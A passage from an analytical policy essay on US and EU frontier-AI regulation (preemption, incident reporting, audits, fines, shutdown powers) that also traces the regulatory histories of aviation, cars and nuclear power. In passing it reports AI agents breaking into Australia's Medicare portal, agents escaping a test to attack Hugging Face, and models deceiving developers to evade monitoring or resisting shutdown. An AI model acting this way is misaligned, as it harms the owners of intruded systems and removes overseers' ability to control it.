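The hardest disagreement is over how far a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws. Companies that operate nationwide say it can be impossible to obey different states' rules at the same time. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require a site to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it would use to do so. He expects small businesses to suffer most and some services to withdraw from states with difficult rules, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal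 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. An AI firm usually offers the same model across the country, so a strict law in California can determine what people in Texas may use, although Texans never voted for the legislators who wrote it. In his order, Trump objects to state laws that reach beyond state borders, and he has warned that "one hostile actor" among the 50 states could stop a project. Catastrophic risks cross state lines too, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave those risks to the federal government.

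Defenders of state rules reply that the states acted because Congress did not. Fiefia says the states' different approaches give federal lawmakers examples to learn from. He objects to a clause in the June draft that would block some state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress set a weak rule and a new danger appeared, states would have to wait for a slow Congress to act again. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally.

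State laws also protect the public if one government fails. Without them, an industry that captured the federal regulator could get the rules it wanted nationwide, but today it would still have to persuade lawmakers in Illinois and Connecticut. A state's voters also have their own democratic claim to its laws, since they elected the legislators who passed them.

Supporters of federal preemption have the better case on rules for businesses that use AI, while opponents have the better case on rules for developers of very large models. Conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses that use AI, yet the Frontier Act would leave state rules for those businesses in place. It would block new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for developers of very large models, which can afford lawyers in every state. A conflict between two states' safety rules would be a serious problem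 for these developers, because they can't easily train a separate model for each state. So far the risk looks modest, since Illinois borrowed from the laws of California and New York.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. If the federal law required an audit every two years, a state could require one every year but not one every three years. This would guarantee a minimum everywhere without giving companies the single rule they want. Someone would also have to decide which law was stronger when one required frequent, narrow audits and the other required thorough ones less often.

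Obernolte had not accepted the change by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A bill without his support might pass a House with a Democratic majority, but Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature would be harder to get. Supporters of broad preemption still have a few weeks before the old Congress ends to attach it to a must-pass bill, and government funding runs out on 11 December. Nat Purser, the audit advocate, told AP that public attention and the spread of state laws had created "real dealmaking potential" for the next Congress. At a conference on 1 December, Schruers also expected some federal movement, but Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year and Fiefia was not confident of one.

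## The powers governments have over AI firms

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed safety laws for frontier models, but Congress has not. The powers these laws create differ greatly in strength. From weakest to strongest, a government can make a firm publish information, report accidents, submit to outside review, pay fines, get permission before it acts, or stop.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the three state laws. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both borrow much of its wording. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual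 revenue.

The EU's AI Act puts some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and adds more for models that could pose a "systemic risk". The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems in products already covered by EU safety rules. The amendment did not postpone the European Commission's powers over model developers, which began on 2 August 2026.

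| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside review | Firm describes its own arrangements | Firm describes its own arrangements | Yearly audit | Outside testing of the most capable models; Commission can also run its own |
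| Filing before operating | None | Every two years | Every year | Notice to the Commission for the most advanced models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to take a model off the market | No | No | No | Yes |

### Publishing and reporting

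Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a safety plan. The plan describes how the firm decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, and how it handles the risks of using the model internally. The firm must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. About every three months, it sends state officials a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

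Under these laws, a firm writes its own safety plan and the state can fine it for breaking that plan. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach, so a firm with a vague plan runs less legal risk than one that makes precise promises. A firm can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published such plans voluntarily, so the law's main effect on those firms is to make their promises enforceable.

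Enforcement will depend heavily on employees who report problems, because state officials rely mostly on information from the firms themselves. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Firms must report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, with a catastrophe defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An incident counts without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk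 of catastrophe. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

Most voters would not see these reports, because the states exempt them from public-records requests and publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Officials have good reasons to keep the reports secret, since a detailed account of how an agent broke into a network could help other attackers. But a secret report cannot become a focusing event, so public pressure will still depend on firms, victims or journalists revealing what happened.

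### Outside review

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the firm, and the firm cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the firm may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The firm must publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

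The audit checks whether the firm has met the law's requirements, including following its own safety plan. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak plan. The audit is still useful because it would expose a firm that published a demanding plan and ignored it, but passing it is much easier than proving that a model is safe.

The European Commission can go further, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Its AI Office, which oversees these models, first demands documents. If those are not enough, or if its panel of scientific experts raises an alert, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A firm that refuses access can be fined even if its model is harmless.

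### What a fine costs

The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California, and the maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million in New York and Illinois. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. Fines for several violations could add up, but no court has yet decided how to count violations. Only each state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

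Legislators had considered larger fines. SB 53's maximum was once $10 million. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto that bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. The largest of these proposed fines, $30 million, equals about five hours of OpenAI's current revenue.

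The European Commission's *Article 101* limits EU fines to 3% of a firm's turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with $50 billion in turnover, the limit would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. If the firm is growing fast, the fine would be a smaller share of its current revenue. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. For a developer with less than €500 million in turnover, €15 million is more than 3%, so the law can fine a small firm a larger share of its turnover than a large firm.

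Any board would take a $1.5 billion fine seriously, but even if the Commission were certain to impose it, the fine would cost the firm less than the precaution in the trillion-dollar example, which costs $2 billion a year. For precautions that expensive, a government needs the power to withhold permission or to stop the firm.

### Permission to operate

Licensing shifts the burden of proof from officials to the firm. When a government relies on fines, a firm can release a model and officials must later show that it broke a rule. A firm that needs a licence must satisfy officials before release, as drug makers do, so slow decisions delay the firm instead of leaving the public exposed.

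New York and Illinois require large AI developers to register but do not license them. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the firm's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the laws do not authorise officials to reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that operates without a statement must pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid fees.

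No current American law requires a safety licence for a frontier model. According to WLRN, the Frontier Act would license the organisations that assess AI firms, not the firms. A bill that Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce comes closer to requiring a licence for models. Crowell & Moring reports that it would prohibit models that can design more capable successors until federal guardrails are in place, and would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

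### Orders to stop

Of the four laws, only the EU's lets officials remove a model. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission plans to use talks first, calling technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a firm offers during formal talks to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

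Withdrawing a model from sale does not necessarily stop its developer from using it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if courts accept that reading, the Act would apply only after a model has escaped.

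The Frontier Act would cover this gap. Along with provisions on safety plans, incident reports and outside assessment, it would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against development, deployment or internal use that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Firms that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Officials could therefore act before a release, but only if they knew about the danger and were willing to call it imminent.

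The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. The government would therefore step in later than under the Frontier Act, and possibly too late. A shutdown order also works only on copies the firm controls, so other people can keep running a model if its weights have been published or stolen.

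The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar is the most restrictive of the three. It would pause advanced development and permanently ban superintelligence. What the ban covers depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring lists criteria that include being able to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. AI already speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems, so if meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would probably cover models that firms sell today. If a model had to meet them all, a firm could legally build something very dangerous by making sure that humans could shut it down.

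Under both the Frontier Act and the Kill Switch Act, the official who gives the order works for the president. Even if either bill became law, its strongest power could therefore go unused until Trump left office.

### What officials know

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government could not have responded, whatever its legal powers, because it did not know about the breach.

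The American state laws might not have required the breach to be reported even if all of them had been in force and had applied in Australia. A breach with minor effects, meaning no death, injury or billion-dollar loss, would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and shown an increased risk of catastrophe. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers would have covered it.

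Deadlines also come later for firms that monitor their agents poorly. California's 15 days begin when the firm discovers the incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois begin when it has enough facts to suspect one. To correct this weakness, a law would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

The definition of a frontier model may leave a larger gap. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, the state laws do not treat those as frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish risk assessments for them or report incidents involving them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition. The EU has less of this problem because it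 presumes a systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

The European Commission began using its new powers within a month. In late August 2026 it sent formal questions about security, outside testing and monitoring to developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also questioned more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which of those had happened in Europe.

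Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic again in an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both firms had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the firms did not always know what their own agents were doing. If so, a stricter duty to answer questions will not be enough, because firms cannot disclose incidents they have not noticed.

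The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus gave the office more to supervise, including AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

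Britain and the United States have testing institutes that depend on firms' cooperation. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute £100 million to start work in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Congress provided only about $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That year, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release.

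Voluntary access can teach officials much more than a published safety plan. In December 2026 the British institute reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But a firm can withdraw its cooperation when the results become embarrassing or the tests take too long. A regulator with both the Commission's right of access and the British institute's engineers would be much stronger than either body.

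### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government's most forceful step against an AI firm has been the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it keep a supplier's products out of military systems. The designation was not meant to slow AI down. The Pentagon made it after Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

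The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army that depends on software has reason to worry if the supplier can change how the software behaves, especially if the supplier disapproves of the mission. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing the company for its views.

Two federal courts reached conflicting conclusions. In August 2026 a court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one and accepted the security argument, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Because the laws differed, the second ruling did not simply overturn the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and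 the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The security argument conflicts with what many safety advocates want. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, while the Pentagon treated a developer's continuing influence over its models as a danger. Congress could reconcile the two by specifying who may use that control and when. A firm cannot do this by contract if the government refuses all conditions.

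It is hard to know whether the public would side with the Pentagon or Anthropic. Lundgren and Tallberg found a preference for government rules on AI in warfare, which supports the Pentagon's claim that a supplier should not decide. The preference for safety favours Anthropic, because the government was refusing restrictions rather than writing its own. Voters had no part in the decision, which officials made under existing powers, without a new law or an election. They used those powers against a firm that wanted more limits on its product. Making the government stronger would therefore not by itself bring AI firms closer to what the public wants.

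### Can firms move out of reach?

Relocating does little to help a firm avoid a law that depends on where it sells rather than where it is based. This weakens the argument, often made by opponents of strict rules, that firms will move away. The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). New York's law covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state. A firm that moved its head office to Texas would still have to comply unless it also gave up its customers in New York.

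Whether a firm would leave a market because of its rules depends on the size of the market. A firm that earns $2 billion a year in profit from a region would complain but stay if the region's rules cost it $300 million a year. If the profit were only $100 million, it would leave. Large markets can therefore impose strict rules more easily than small ones, and small ones gain by acting together. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, New York and California make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Because the three states' laws are so similar, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a national standard in practice.

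Control over market access gives a government much less protection from agents that attack from abroad. OpenAI did not need permission to sell in Australia for its agent to break into the Medicare portal. Australia could threaten to restrict OpenAI's sales afterwards, but it could not inspect a test under way in another country.

Governments have more direct power over AI firms that have data centers in their country. Amazon can abandon a site in Ohio before construction starts, but it cannot quickly move a finished building with its power lines and thousands of chips. If a firm ignored an order to stop, officials could enter the building or cut off its electricity. The United States is the main holder of this power because so much of the computing capacity is there. Firms can still choose a more lenient country for their next site.

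Governments may also protect their own firms from foreign rules. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If he threatened European exports in response, the Commission would have to weigh AI safety against the interests of carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI.

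### Competition with China

The other version of the argument is about rivals the rules don't cover. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that the objection he hears to safety rules is competition with China. If the rules slow American firms, a Chinese firm may build the most powerful systems first, and Americans would then face the same dangers with less control over them.

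How much a rule helps China depends on whether its delays add up. Suppose American firms lead Chinese firms by eight months and a new rule requires two months of testing for each model. If a firm can train its next model while officials test the last one, each release comes two months later, so the lead shrinks to six months and stays there. If the firm must wait for approval before it starts the next model, each model adds another two months of delay, and the lead is gone after four models.

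By this reasoning, competition with China is a poor argument against disclosure and incident reporting. A firm can write a safety plan or report a break-in without interrupting training, and $1 million fines will not bankrupt it. The argument is much stronger against a long pause that applies only to American firms. It also has some force against the Frontier Act's emergency orders, although protecting a firm as a national asset is harder to justify when its model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe.

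China also regulates its own AI companies. Since 2023, it has required many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules mostly concern political content, so they are weak evidence that China would prevent a catastrophe. But they show that a government can require approval before release and still have a competitive AI industry.

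The United States can also slow China directly by restricting advanced chips, which come from very few suppliers. For each month that export controls delay Chinese developers, American firms could spend a month on testing without losing ground. Crowell & Moring expects that Congress may tighten these controls before the end of the year. Smuggling and renting computing power in other countries weaken the controls, and in the long run the controls give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

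Export controls buy time, but they do not make Chinese models safer, and a Chinese agent could break into an Australian database just as an American one did. Liccardo wants to let American firms and universities work with Chinese counterparts on common safety measures, testing methods and ways to verify compliance. An American president who accepted a joint limit would need evidence that Chinese developers were keeping to it. Verification is the difficult part, because governments still struggle to find out what firms in their own countries are doing.

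## The record of aviation, cars, nuclear power and social media

Regulators of aeroplanes, cars and nuclear reactors also get much of their information from the companies they supervise. Flying and driving have still become far safer since governments began to regulate them. In Germany, though, public fear of nuclear accidents led the government to close reactors, and the coal power that replaced them probably killed more people than the reactors would have. American social media companies faced few rules for two decades. These histories help to show what companies do voluntarily, what makes governments intervene, and the good and harm that regulation does.

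### Aviation before the 737 MAX

In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry asked for federal safety rules because they doubted that flying could become a large business without them. Congress passed the first such law in 1926. Airlines were already under pressure because people avoided flying, but a careful airline could do little about this, since crashes by careless competitors frightened its passengers too.

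Later aviation rules often followed accidents. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia in 1974, the FAA required large aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Government investigators publish the causes of serious crashes, so airlines can learn from each other's mistakes.

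Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Rules were not the only cause of this 39-fold improvement. Engines and navigation also got better, and airlines would have bought some of the new equipment without being required to, because a crash destroys an expensive aircraft.

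### How the 737 MAX passed inspection

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, an article on the travel blog View from the Wing. The FAA therefore authorises some Boeing employees to check designs and finished aircraft. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA while they do this work.

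Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month inquiry by the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how planes with this software entered passenger service.

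In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees representing the FAA agreed.

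In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, software that could push an aircraft's nose down. Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, without knowing that the software had changed. The finished system relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

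The committee blamed competition with Airbus, Boeing's concealment of information, and "regulatory capture" at the FAA, where managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. Democratic staff wrote the report, but surveys at Boeing and the FAA support much of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure". In a later FAA survey, 43% of the employees who replied thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

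Stricter enforcement alone would not have solved the problem. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, and Boeing had no duty to disclose the simulator test. An auditor checking only for compliance might have passed the aircraft.

Airlines did not make up for the regulator's weakness, although they were the customers and would lose aircraft and passengers in a crash. They wanted to avoid paying for simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required it. Lion Air asked about simulator training in 2017, and Boeing staff talked the airline out of it. Customers who have to rely on the seller's description of a product cannot easily insist on protection against a fault they don't know about.

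### The response to 346 deaths

Investors reacted little to the first crash. Boeing's shares fell at first but reached a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash. After the second crash, they fell by about 11% in two days.

Some airlines stopped flying the MAX immediately after the second crash, but American Airlines and Southwest continued until the government stopped them. China, the EU and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. The US grounding lasted 20 months. Airlines cancelled hundreds of orders, but they had few alternatives, since only Airbus sold a comparable aircraft and its factories had years of orders to fill. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200.

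Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the crashes and the grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars. Boeing's board removed the chief executive in December 2019. This was a much harsher penalty than airlines had suffered in the share-price studies, but much of it depended on governments, because Boeing could not deliver the aircraft, or collect most of the money for them, until regulators allowed them to fly.

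The criminal case against Boeing had less effect. The Justice Department charged the company in 2021 with defrauding the government but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that deal, and after Trump took office the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new deal required Boeing to pay $444.5 million for victims' families and a $243.6 million fine, and to spend $455 million on its own safety and compliance programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The judge said the new deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to stop it.

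Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing entirely, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). A jury had already acquitted the only employee they charged, a former chief technical pilot. Some of the victims' families wanted a trial, but an appeals court refused in May 2026 to rehear their case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Another appeals court reversed a decision that let investors who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

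The FAA took back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. From November 2019 its own inspectors issued the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and from February 2022 they did the same for the 787. In 2023 FAA officials tried to return the work to Boeing, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so.

In January 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The FAA then capped production of the MAX (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). It later proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some connected with the blowout (Newsmax). The cap probably hurt Boeing more than a fine of that size would, because it limited how many aircraft the company could sell. Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks in September 2025.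 The agency found eight months of consistent quality and let Boeing fully resume issuing certificates on 20 July 2026 (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026).

These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches an approved design, so they would not have caught MCAS, which was part of the design. Congress addressed that weakness in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and giving the FAA more control over which of their employees act on its behalf. The agency still relies on those employees because hiring enough engineers to replace them would be slow and expensive.

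### Cars after 1966

Car makers offered some safety features before the government required them. In 1956 Ford advertised padded dashboards and optional seat belts, but Chevrolet outsold it, and many people in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Historians dispute whether safety affected Ford's sales, but that conclusion discouraged other companies from trying the same thing.

By the mid-1960s, about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, mostly one or two at a time, and no crash had become a focusing event. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticised the Chevrolet Corvair and weak federal standards. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate panel in March 1966. That September a new law, passed by both chambers of Congress without a vote against it, gave the federal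 government power to set safety standards for cars.

The law led to rules on seat belts, brakes, doors, fuel tanks and eventually airbags. The risk of death for occupants of the average vehicle on the road was 56% lower in 2012 than in the late 1950s, according to the NHTSA, which sets the standards. The agency more recently estimated that safety technologies prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, Collision Repair Mag reports.

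In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, published by the NHTSA, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) tried to separate what federal safety standards achieved from what car makers did voluntarily. The costs include more expensive vehicles and the extra fuel needed to carry heavier equipment. The benefits include a dollar value assigned to longer and healthier lives. All amounts are in 2019 dollars and cover 1968 to 2019.

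| | Safety features added voluntarily | Safety features due to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $464 billion | $586 billion |
| Benefit | $6.4 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $14 | $19 |
| Benefit per dollar, counting only economic savings | $3.10 | $3.90 |

By this estimate, car makers would have provided more than a third of the benefit without the rules, so market pressure mattered. But the rules added more, and at a lower cost for each dollar of benefit. The split is uncertain because the agency was evaluating its own rules and nobody can observe how many cars would have had airbags without a legal requirement. A company may add a feature early because it expects a rule, which makes the market look more effective than it was. It might also have added a required feature a few years later without the rule, which makes the rule look more effective than it was.

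Some rules needed the public's cooperation. Federal law required seat belts in new cars by 1968, but only about 14% of Americans wore them in the early 1980s. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them, according to ABC17 News. Other states followed, and by 2019 about 90% of people in front seats wore them.

Public opposition also ended one safety rule. Many cars from the 1974 model year would not start until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Drivers hated this, and before the end of 1974 Congress prohibited the agency from requiring it. In 1969, officials first proposed a rule that would have led to airbags, but manufacturers resisted for years, and the law did not require airbags in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

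### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that new car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. A safer car makes a crash less dangerous, so drivers may go faster or pay less attention. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment. If drivers in safer cars had 20% more crashes, the equipment would save no lives overall.

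Peltzman estimated how road deaths between 1947 and 1965 varied with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He used this relationship to predict deaths after the safety rules began, and the actual total was about as high as predicted. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying, as one would expect if people drove safer cars more dangerously.

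His result depends on assuming that the pattern before 1966 would otherwise have continued, which is doubtful for a period of rapid social change. His data also ended in 1972, when many cars on the road were older than the rules. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) used data from more years and found that the rules had saved lives on balance, even with some riskier driving.

Later researchers looked for the effect in narrower settings. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that state seat belt laws reduced deaths inside cars without a detectable rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, though the laws saved fewer lives than officials had claimed. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) studied professional racing drivers, who have strong reasons to use any extra safety to go faster. The drivers crashed more often as their cars became safer, but not often enough to cancel the reduction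 in injuries.

The evidence therefore suggests that drivers offset at most part of the rules' benefits. Official estimates of those benefits may still be too high, because a study of how well an airbag protects people in a crash can miss an increase in the number of crashes. But the estimated benefits are so much larger than the cost that drivers would have had to undo about 95% of the benefits before the rules stopped being worthwhile.

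### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but it changed American nuclear regulation more than most fatal accidents change other industries. The government required better control rooms, more training and detailed emergency plans, and the plants' owners set up their own system of peer inspection. These changes may also have contributed to the fall in serious incidents that Trout credits largely to insurers.

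Construction also became much slower and more expensive, though the accident was only part of the reason. Costs were already rising before 1979, and utilities had cut back their orders as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that contains a reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation may also have caused some of the soft costs, for example when companies had to redesign a plant halfway through construction.

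A rule that makes a reactor safer can make society less safe if it costs so much that utilities burn coal instead. The clearest evidence comes from Germany.

### Germany's phase-out

Nuclear plants once produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity, but people protested against them from the 1970s on. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 strengthened the opposition. A government that included the Green Party later banned new reactors and agreed to close the existing ones by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the lives of the newer reactors into the 2030s.

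After the Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, an estimated 250,000 people protested across Germany. Chancellor Merkel almost immediately suspended the extensions of reactor lifetimes and took eight older reactors offline. By May the government had returned to the plan of closing every reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. The political response took about two months and followed a change in public opinion, not an increase in the danger from German reactors.

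*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated how closing ten reactors between 2011 and 2017 affected electricity and health. It used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures.

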